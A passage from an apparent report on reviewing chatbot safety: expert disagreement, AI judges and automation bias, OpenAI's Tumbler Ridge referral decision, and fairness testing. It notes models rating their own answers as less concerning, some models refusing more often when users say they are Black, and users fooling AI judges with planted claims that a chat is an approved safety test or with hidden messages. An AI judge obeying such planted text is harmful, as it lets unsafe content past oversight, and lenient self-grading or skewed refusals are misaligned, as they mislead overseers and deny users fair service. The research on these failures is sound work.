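The scores for boundaries are not random, but the evidence that each psychiatrist applied a consistent philosophy is weaker than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They interpret Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others, but on their rubric a high score means less danger. Of the three psychiatrists, Rater C apparently considered the replies safest, yet gave them the lowest scores for empathy and boundaries. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so we don't know how often they would have given a different score if they had rated it again later.

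Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish disagreements caused by mistakes in doing the task, by unclear rules and by different values. To do this, they used a dataset in which 123 people had each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. They trained a simple model on each person's labels to infer the rules that person seemed to follow.

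Some people apparently misunderstood the task. The instructions asked them to judge only the chatbot, but they marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others marked replies as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting, a case the rules didn't clearly cover.

Differences between groups looked more like differences in values. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly steered the conversation to Mount Everest, millennials were more likely than older people to call the reply unsafe. The method shows where people differ but not why, so it can't prove that values were the cause.

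How a panel should handle a disagreement depends on its cause. If a reviewer has misunderstood the task or missed evidence, the panel should correct the judgement and fix whatever misled the reviewer, because averaging the judgements would keep part of the mistake. The fitness company took this approach when its moderator hadn't seen the wrestler's age.

Some reviewers are inconsistent, and a company can detect this by slipping old cases back into their queue. If reviewers often reverse their own decisions, adding more reviewers and taking a majority vote will help, because random errors tend to cancel out.

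If the rule is unclear, the person responsible for the policy should decide what it means, add an example and recheck earlier cases that depended on it. That decision can also involve a choice of values. For example, requiring an AI reminder in every reply would favour Rater C's view of what users need over Rater A's.

When experts understand the rule and the evidence and still disagree, the average of a larger panel mainly reflects which experts the company recruited. For example, a panel of nine that included six psychiatrists who share Rater A's views would produce a stable average close to Rater A's opinion.

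Test panels can keep such disagreements instead of forcing one label. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation. Their agreement was low (average kappa 0.33), and the paper treats their disagreement as a measure of how hard the case is. A benchmark could also accept any reply that at least one competent expert would defend, but it would then accept replies that other experts consider dangerous.

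Researchers have also built software that tries to keep real differences and discard careless labels. *NUTMEG* (Ivey and Gauch, 2025) uses information about people's backgrounds to do this, and on artificial data its method recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining votes. It may work less well for experts whose backgrounds don't predict their opinions. For example, Raters A and C are both child and adolescent psychiatrists, but their average scores were further apart than those of any other pair. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) avoids this problem by grouping people by how they label, and its method predicted labels on subjective tasks better than majority voting. But three reviewers are too few to form groups, so these methods suit large pools of labellers better than panels.

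A live panel has to act even if its experts never agree. Its decision can stand as the company's decision without proving the dissenter wrong, so it matters less here than in testing that there may be no right answer. The company should choose the decision rule before it sees the case, so that a manager can't pick the rule that gives the result they want. It should also record how the panel split, because engineers who later train a classifier on the case as a plain "violation" would be treating a contested opinion as a fact.

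Jafari and colleagues suggest that strong disagreement among experts should trigger human review or make the model more cautious. Human review is sensible, but more caution would favour some of their experts' views over others. Rater B worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat", and a model that became more guarded whenever experts disagreed might produce more such replies.

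## Can AI judges replace human reviewers?

An AI judge can stand in for one reviewer on clearly worded questions. The evidence that it can replace a panel on borderline cases is weak, partly because people disagree so much about those cases that the right answer is unclear. Having a person check the judge's verdicts is of limited help because people often accept a machine's mistakes.

### How an AI judge works

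Software sends an AI judge its instructions, the rubric and the case, and the judge replies with a grade and often its reasons.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to test how nine chatbots treat vulnerable people. A language model played the user, for example someone with psychosis who wanted the chatbot to approve a risky plan. After up to ten exchanges, Claude Opus 4.5 scored the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 scales, 13 of them about mental health. It followed about 1,260 words of general instructions and a rubric of nearly 5,000 words, and it had to quote passages to support each score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each exchange separately, without seeing the rest of the conversation.

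In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) gave their judges much less to do at once. Each request contained a user's message, a chatbot's answer and a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer validated the user's delusion. This takes more requests but makes it easier to find out which questions the judge gets wrong.

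To validate a judge, researchers have people grade some of the same cases and measure how well the grades agree. They also need to know how well people agree with each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, six people each labelled 30 replies. The judge's kappa with them was 0.71, and their kappa with one another was 0.76, so the judge agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

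### What 27 doctors showed

Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors, 24 in the UK and three in the US, and checked their medical licences. The doctors rated 375 exchanges from the simulated conversations on a scale from 1 (safe and appropriate) to 10 (clearly harmful). They didn't know which chatbot had replied or how the judge had scored it. Most exchanges received one rating and about a hundred received two or three, which made 488 ratings in all.

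The doctors' ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's scores and 0.41 with each other. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The judge's scores therefore predicted a doctor's ratings at least as well as another doctor's ratings did.

The judge would still be only about as accurate as the average of two doctors, and less accurate than a panel of three, if each doctor's rating combines an opinion that all doctors share with some random variation. On that assumption, one doctor's rating would have a correlation of √0.41, or 0.64, with the shared opinion. The average of two doctors would reach 0.76, and the average of three would reach 0.82. The judge's correlation of 0.49 with a single doctor implies a correlation of 0.49/0.64, or about 0.77, with the shared opinion.

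That estimate is rough and probably too favorable to the judge. Weilnhammer and colleagues chose exchanges from all ten of the judge's score levels, so the doctors saw many clearly safe and clearly harmful replies, which are easier to agree on than borderline ones. Only ten doctors gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings and employs one of the lead researchers, though its chatbot was not among the nine.

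The judge was very consistent. Rewording the rubric or shortening the instructions barely changed its scores, and when GPT-5.2 regraded the conversations, its overall risk scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Claude's. These results don't show that the scores were accurate. A psychiatrist's scores for whole conversations agreed well with the judge's (an intraclass correlation of 0.73), but that psychiatrist had helped design the test.

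Weilnhammer and colleagues also used four of the tested chatbots as judges. These models rated their own answers as less concerning than other models rated the same answers. The researchers found no general leniency towards other models from the same company, so a company that uses its own AI to grade a new model should at least choose a different model as the judge.

### One judge or several?

Reese and colleagues compared single AI judges with a jury of three. They turned published descriptions of patients with psychosis into 16 messages to a chatbot and collected responses from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Two people independently answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 responses, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. They then discussed their differences to produce 448 agreed labels.

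Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa with those labels was 0.75, Qwen's was 0.68 and Kimi K2's was 0.56. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74. The jury may have gained nothing because the two weaker judges could outvote Gemini. A difference of 0.01 on 16 messages is too little evidence that one judge is better than a jury. Three equally strong judges might also have done better. Still, the result suggests that a company should choose a good judge before it pays for extra ones.

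Agreement also depended heavily on the question. Gemini matched the human labels perfectly on whether an answer failed to recommend professional help, and the jury scored 0.97. But the jury scored only 0.34 on whether an answer embellished the delusion. A company that looked only at the overall figure of 0.74 might use the jury for a question on which it agrees poorly with human reviewers.

The human labels are also open to question. The two raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. Their rubric counted challenging a delusion as a fault, although Reese and colleagues cite guidelines that encourage clinicians to help patients re-evaluate their beliefs. A judge that followed this rule could fail an answer that some psychiatrists would defend. Every message described psychosis, so the test can't show whether the judges would mistake a novelist's plot for a delusion.

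### Why matching human labels is a weak test

An AI judge's agreement with human reviewers is hard to interpret when more than one answer is reasonable. A reviewer in the nurse's case might think both "yes" and "no" are defensible answers about the chatbot's level of detail, but the form allows only one. If reviewers choose "yes" when unsure and the judge chooses "no", they will appear to disagree even though they see the case the same way.

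In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The judge that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers.

Combining people's ratings into one label can also make an AI judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often compare the judge with the panel's median rating but compare people with one another. The median is steadier than one person's rating, so it is easier for the judge to match.

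He and colleagues re-examined three sets of ratings from software engineering. In one, six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reasons for changes to their code. On the notes that divided people most, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human rater. Its agreement with the median human rating was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha). When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, the figure was 0.57, and the gap could easily have been chance. GPT-4 appears much better if its score is instead compared with the people's agreement with one another, which was only 0.40.

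Testing only disputed cases also makes AI judges seem better than they are compared with human raters, because researchers have picked the cases on which those raters agreed least. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human raters on disputed summaries of computer code. But when He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place, that person seemed to beat the others by a similar margin.

Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all scored below the fairer human baseline on each of the nine overall measures. Grading notes about code is very different from grading a chat about suicide, so the gap may differ in size, but the flaw in the comparison could affect any panel. Weilnhammer and colleagues avoided that flaw by comparing the judge with individual doctors.

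### When a person checks the AI's verdict

A company can also have the AI judge first and a person confirm or reverse its verdict. OpenAI's reviewers do something similar when they assess conversations that software has flagged. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's verdict too readily, which also worries the UK data regulator.

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied this arrangement with AI-generated video ads. Reviewers looked for scenes that showed the product incorrectly, such as trousers with an extra pocket. On 60 ads, reviewers who saw an AI judge's findings marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who saw the same ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One of these two reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without.

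People may miss faults when they work alone, or they may copy the judge's mistakes. On other ads, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, it caught nearly all the faults, but only 46% of its flags were right. In the main test, reviewers accepted 75% of its product findings. They could have trusted the judge too much, or the main test could have had a higher share of faulty scenes, since the judge flagged far more of them. If its error rates were the same in both sets, about 65% of the scenes in the main test were faulty, and reviewers working alone missed more than half of the faults. These are rough estimates because those scenes have no independent labels. Reviewers didn't accept everything, since they rejected 153 of the 187 flags for mispronounced words.

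Medical questions with known answers make it easier to tell good advice from bad. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians each answer 16 questions about skin conditions. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

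The sources seemed to have a strong effect when the physician was right and the AI was wrong. If physicians thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). If they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (35%). These samples are small, and physicians who already found the AI convincing may have been more willing to say that a source supported it. Still, an AI judge that quotes passages to justify its scores could mislead reviewers in the same way.

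Other experiments found anything from slight to severe bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made a harmful error by adopting wrong AI advice in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%), but those 12 were one in ten of the 120 observations where the AI was wrong. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less than the correct ones.

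Experience makes reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

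The setting also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. This is encouraging for a pharmacist checking a dose, but less so for a tired moderator who has already reviewed dozens of cases that day.

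### Do countermeasures work?

Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the AI's verdict. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this but still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but a few dangerous reversals can go unnoticed in average scores.

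Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's verdict still gives the company an independent opinion and shows how often each reviewer switches to the AI's side. But a person has to review the whole case anyway, so the AI saves little time.

Companies can also make rejecting a verdict no harder than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check companies' greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The UK data regulator's advice to record reasons for overriding an AI could likewise discourage reviewers from doing so. Asking for a short reason when they agree as well would remove that imbalance.

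A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Starting participants with three wrong figures also had no clear effect, so briefly showing reviewers that the AI makes mistakes may not make them more careful. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

A company that plants errors to test its reviewers, as the UK data regulator suggests, should include difficult ones, because planting only obvious errors would lead it to overestimate its reviewers. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules. The experiment didn't test whether planting errors makes people more careful.

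Some evidence supports limiting caseloads. Working without AI findings, one of Agarwaal and colleagues' reviewers marked 25% of scenes as wrong in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while their median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the same reviewer marked 61% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 59% in the last 20. This doesn't prove that the findings kept the reviewer alert, because someone who accepted every finding without looking could also mark a steady share of scenes.

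### Should AI judges settle routine cases?

The strongest argument for AI judges is how much work they can do. Weilnhammer and colleagues paid doctors $65 for a session of about 16 exchanges. At that rate, having one doctor rate all 6,329 exchanges in the test would have cost about $26,000 and taken about 145 hours. An AI judge applies the same rubric at any hour, and it could respond to a message about suicide long before a person read it. It also spares reviewers from reading distressing material.

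Much of this saving disappears if a person checks every verdict. In the video ad study, a typical review took 4.1 minutes with the AI's findings and 2.9 without them, because reviewers had to respond to each finding. To save time, a company has to let the AI judge close some cases without human review.

An AI judge can repeat the same mistake in every case it closes. Reviewers marked a problem with the script in 88 reviews of the ads, but the AI judge had passed the script in 60 of them. Adding a second judge may not help if both miss the same problems, as the two judges in the tutoring study sometimes did.

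Users can also try to manipulate the judge, since it reads their words as part of the case. They could add a line to a chat claiming that the conversation is an approved safety test and should pass, or they could disguise harmful content. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, two ways of hiding a message inside other text made all seven automated judges worse at detecting unsafe answers. No judge had both the best detection and the fewest false positives. People can be fooled too, but often by different tricks, which is a reason to keep some human reviewers reading cases the judge has passed.

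A model also can't be held responsible for a decision, so a company still needs a named person who decides what the AI judge may do and answers for its mistakes. The law sets some limits too. In the European Union, for example, online platforms can't leave decisions on users' complaints entirely to automated systems.

A company could reasonably leave a decision to an AI judge if the judge has matched human reviewers on that question and a mistake would be easy to reverse. For example, an AI judge could check whether a reply to someone in crisis recommended professional help, with people reading a random sample of the results. Closing the nurse's account would be a poor use of an AI judge because the panel had read her whole file and still disagreed about her intentions, and a consistent score wouldn't have shown whether she was really a nurse.

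## Who decides when a user may be planning violence?

When a user may be planning violence, a company must decide whether to tell the police, and the staff who spotted the danger may not have the final say. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025 over a ChatGPT user who killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge about eight months later. The company has confirmed much of what happened, but who made the decision is still disputed.

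### The case in order

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then assessed it. They considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI found a violation and banned the account, but did not refer it because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

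According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages. Some saw warning signs of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

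One plaintiff suing OpenAI, whose wife died in the attack, claims that the company's Intelligence and Investigations Team recommended a referral and that the company rejected it twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. The province of British Columbia alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Its lawsuit cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), so it doesn't independently confirm the Journal's report. OpenAI denies that Altman was involved and that it was protecting its valuation, image or stock market listing. No court has ruled on these claims.

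After the ban, the user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users missed. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school before killing herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and passed it to the police. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police to the first account.

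### Four decisions and who makes them

The case involved four decisions, which need different knowledge and different authority.

| Decision | What it depends on | Who is well placed to make it | What happened in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user break the rules? | The messages and the policy | Trained reviewers | OpenAI found a violation and banned the account |
| How dangerous is the user? | Behaviour over time, state of mind, access to weapons | Specialists in assessing threats | Some staff reportedly saw a real danger, but OpenAI found no credible and imminent planning |
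| Should the police know? | The danger, the user's privacy and what the police could do | A named person or panel with authority to act | OpenAI made no referral |
| Who can overrule the people who assessed the case? | The company's rules on authority | Someone with no commercial interest in the result | Disputed |

A reviewer can correctly find that a user broke the rules but have no power to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI stands by the ban, and nobody in the reported discussion seems to have opposed it. But the employees who wanted to contact the police apparently had to persuade senior managers first.

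Published accounts differ on who decided against a referral. According to The Decoder's summary, management made the decision after some staff had urged a referral. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a group of a dozen staff who debated the question and decided against it themselves. O'Leary wrote only that "we" did not identify such planning, which could fit either account. OpenAI's fuller description of its review process, published in April 2026, doesn't name who makes the final decision on a referral or who can reverse it.

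There are good reasons to give managers some control. Someone who has just read a frightening conversation may overestimate the danger, and a company needs to treat similar users alike whichever reviewer gets the case. A police report, unlike a ban, may also bring armed officers to someone's home. But managers are further from the evidence and have to think about the company's reputation.

Every extra approval also makes a referral less likely. Requiring a reviewer, an investigator and a manager to agree works like a unanimous vote, which misses far more real threats than a majority vote does. The process may miss fewer threats if the manager reads the investigator's reasons first, but it is still biased against referral if anyone can stop one and nobody can make one alone.

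A company could reverse that by letting its investigators refer a case themselves unless a named manager stops them in writing. It could also let investigators who are overruled take the case to an outside specialist the same day. That could change the decision in time, while a record of their dissent would help only later.

### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the attack and left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The justice minister said the government would make changes itself if the company didn't do so quickly. O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting.

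She wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now find a risk of imminent violence even if a user hasn't mentioned the target, means or timing in a chat, because someone planning violence may not mention them. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use to flag possible violence. She wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

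The standard has hardly changed, although different evidence can now satisfy it. In April 2026 OpenAI still described the test as an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

The word "imminent" may explain much of what went wrong. The attack came about eight months after the flag, so even someone who had predicted it correctly might not have called it imminent in June. The staff who decided against a referral may therefore have applied a bad rule properly. If so, more flexible criteria would help. The plaintiffs instead allege that investigators wanted a referral and their superiors refused. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI also needs to change who can overrule its investigators. Its published changes don't cover that, and having experts "help" assess cases doesn't give them a vote.

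O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago", which would be before the attack. It isn't clear when the new criteria took effect, or whether anyone applied them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. They would help with old cases only if someone reopened them. In March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral, and said Altman had told him that reassessments were already under way, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

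The statement that OpenAI would now refer the account to the police is believable, but it's a weak test of the new rules because the people who made the statement already knew about the shooting. A referral also might not have prevented the attack, since that would have depended on what the police found and what they could legally do about it.

### Does a company have to warn anyone?

American courts may decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to act. By September 2026, the victims and their families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. They sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they raise questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, as Weichel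 (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

The province also sued in California, on 21 September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

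In early December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. A psychotherapist can have such a duty when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, but OpenAI says it isn't in that position, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI has only the text. But OpenAI also has staff whose job is to look for dangerous users, and they identified one in this case.

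OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. More than 10,000 messages never mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. The refusals are a reasonable defence of the model's answers if the plaintiffs haven't found serious exceptions, but a poor defence of the decision about the user, since someone who keeps asking for things the model refuses may need a closer look. The missing school name matters legally if a duty to warn requires an identifiable victim, but it matters less under OpenAI's new criteria, which no longer depend on the user naming a target.

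The public may soon be able to assess some of this evidence. On 3 December a federal judge refused to keep all the quoted chats secret and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly for weapons instructions and the names of third parties. The parties still have to settle how to handle the complete logs. The court will hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. If OpenAI wins, its referral threshold will remain a company policy that it can change at will, unless lawmakers intervene.

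#### Canada's bill

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called in February for one national threshold at which AI companies must alert the authorities. The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June, but as introduced it doesn't create that threshold. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), companies would have to publish their policies and statistics but would have no duty to report incidents. To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media* adds that chatbot services would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

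If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill requires the chatbot to interrupt immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment, even if the threat isn't imminent. A low threshold is sensible here because an unnecessary referral to a helpline does far less harm than an unnecessary visit from the police.

The bill isn't law. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December, the responsible minister had defended the bill before the committee, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). DLA Piper thinks some of the bill's rules could take years to come into force even if it passes quickly.

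### Should the threshold be lower?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police can combine information that no single company has. The Tumbler Ridge shooter reportedly left warning signs on the gaming platform Roblox as well as on ChatGPT. An AI company can't see whether a user owns a gun or whether officers have been called to the house before. A conversation that looks ambiguous to a reviewer might look alarming to an officer who knows these things.

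But a lower threshold would also flag many more harmless people. In this invented example, a company investigates 10,000 worrying accounts a year, and 20 of their users would go on to attack someone. The strict threshold leads to 800 referrals, about as many as OpenAI would make in a year at its rate for the third quarter of 2026.

| Invented example | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
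| Accounts referred to the police | 800 | 4,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 10 | 16 |
| Harmless users among them | 790 | 3,984 |
| Future attackers missed | 10 | 4 |

The lower threshold leads to reports on six more attackers and 3,194 more harmless people, or about 530 for each extra attacker. If the police could stop half the attackers they heard about, the lower threshold would prevent three more attacks a year. Many people would accept that trade if the attacks were school shootings, but fewer would if most were fist fights or if police visits often went badly.

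The harmless users could include a crime novelist, a teenager furious with a teacher, or someone with a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that causes unwanted thoughts of hurting others. These thoughts horrify the people who have them, and someone too ashamed to tell a doctor might well describe them to a chatbot. A visit from armed officers could traumatize that person, and during a mental health crisis it could be dangerous.

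Some people would also stop asking for help. A man frightened by his own anger may turn to a chatbot to calm down, but not if he thinks it will report him. He might say nothing or move to a service that nobody monitors. Switching is easy. According to OpenAI's court filing, the shooter complained about ChatGPT's newer, safer replies and wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. She was reacting to the replies, not to a threat of police involvement, but a lower threshold for reporting could also drive away people who would never have hurt anyone.

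At four hours each, the 3,200 additional referrals in the example would also need more than six full-time investigators, not counting the work for the police. If the company didn't hire them, the most urgent cases could wait longer behind the doubtful ones.

A legal duty to report could also be challenged under Canada's constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's legal review, lists this protection and freedom of expression among the rights the bill could affect. A law that forced companies to pass private conversations to the police would probably face a stronger challenge than one that makes them publish statistics.

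A moderately lower threshold for referral to the police still seems reasonable for threats of mass killing, because missing one could do so much harm, but only if specialists assess each case first. The case for involving the police is weaker for less serious threats. A company also has options between a ban and a referral. After a ban, it could have a specialist reread the account a week later, or search for a new account opened by the same user. A ban with no follow-up may be a poor response to someone truly dangerous, because it warns them that the company has noticed and ends a conversation the company could have monitored.

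### Why one case can't set the threshold

Everyone who reads the messages from June 2025 now knows what happened next, so details that looked ambiguous at the time will seem like obvious warnings.

The case shows that the old process failed to alert the police to a future killer, but not how much lower the threshold should be. Many lower thresholds would have caught her, including one so low that it reported every user who described a shooting. To choose between them, a company needs to know how many other people wrote similar messages and never hurt anyone, and those people don't appear in the news or in lawsuits. Most automated flags are false because real harm is rare. Reports to the police have the same problem, and each false one brings a harmless person to police attention.

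The reassessment that Canada's AI minister requested could provide part of the answer. If OpenAI applied its new criteria to a year of flagged accounts and published the result, outsiders would know how many more people it would report under the new rules. To test the effect of hindsight, it could also mix in old cases with known outcomes and give them to specialists who don't recognise them. If the specialists referred the June 2025 account but also half of the harmless ones, the new criteria would look much less impressive. According to Osman, the minister also wants the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the new rules, and its experts would be a better choice than OpenAI to run this test.

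Companies also need to know what happened after each referral. The police could report whether they found a plan, a weapon or nothing, and whether the visit harmed anyone. OpenAI's count of more than 200 referrals in a quarter doesn't include this information. If the police found nothing after a high share of referrals, that would suggest the threshold was too low, although officers can also find nothing when they visit someone who is still dangerous.

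Missed cases are harder to count. After an attack, investigators can check whether the attacker used a chatbot and whether the company had flagged the account, which would identify some of the misses. A successful referral is very hard to identify, because the attack never happens and nobody can be sure that it would have. Researchers could better estimate the effect of referrals by comparing users just above the referral threshold with users just below it, who should be similar apart from the referral. If far fewer of the referred users later faced charges for violence, the referrals were probably preventing some of it.

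One company might have only a few attacks to learn from in a year, so this comparison would need data from several companies and a secure way to link accounts to police records. Under Bill C-34, a new Digital Safety Commission could give approved researchers access to companies' data. Researchers would need a separate agreement for the police records, and many users would reasonably object to having their chats matched against those records.

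## How can an organisation tell whether its decisions are fair?

An organisation needs to check three things: whether the assistant's answers are fair, whether flags and panel decisions treat users fairly, and whether decisions are consistent from one case to the next. It can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a panel that suspended every user who wrote in Arabic would be consistent but unfair.

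| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the assistant answer some groups differently? | The difference in refusals or quality scores between prompts that are identical except for the user's group |
| Do flags and panel decisions fall unevenly on groups? | For each group, the share of harmless users the company wrongly penalises and the share of violations it misses |
| Do like cases get like decisions? | The share of closed cases that get the same decision from a second panel that doesn't know the first result |

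OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of how their assistants answer political questions. Those tests don't cover bans or panel decisions, where users can unfairly lose their accounts.

### Paired testing

In a paired test, the tester sends two prompts that differ in only one detail, such as the user's name, dialect, language, religion or political side. The tester then compares the answers and asks whether that detail justifies any difference. The method needs no data about real users, because the tester invents the users.

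Suppose two users with type 1 diabetes ask how to fast safely, one for Ramadan and the other for Lent. Ramadan usually means no food or drink from dawn to sunset for about a month, while many Christians keep Lent by giving up certain foods or eating less on a few days. Going all day without food is riskier than this for someone who takes insulin, so a stronger warning to the Muslim user is justified. Lecturing the user about religion or refusing to discuss the fast at all would not be justified.

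A tester can settle doubtful cases with a third prompt, such as one that describes the Ramadan fast but leaves out the religion. If this prompt gets detailed advice and the Muslim user's prompt gets a refusal, the mention of religion probably caused the difference. In general, a difference is justified if it follows from a fact that would matter whoever the user was, such as the hours without food or the country whose crisis line the user needs.

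One pair proves little, because small changes in wording can change an answer. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. They measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own arguments for and against. About 88% of the variation was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, mostly because the researchers worded the requests differently.

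Repeating one pair many times doesn't solve this. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports 144,402 responses from 19 models, but they came from only 35 pairs of texts, each with the same content in standard American English and African American English. The researchers therefore averaged the results for each text before comparing the dialects. Counting every response as separate evidence would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

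#### Saying who you are, or sounding like it

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether models react to a user's stated identity or to their dialect. It asked two small open models to complete 2,219 sentences on race, gender, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

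Users who said they were Black got more refusals, while users who wrote in dialect got almost none but received more negative answers, especially on politics and religion. A company that tested only stated identities would therefore miss that dialect has the opposite effect on refusals.

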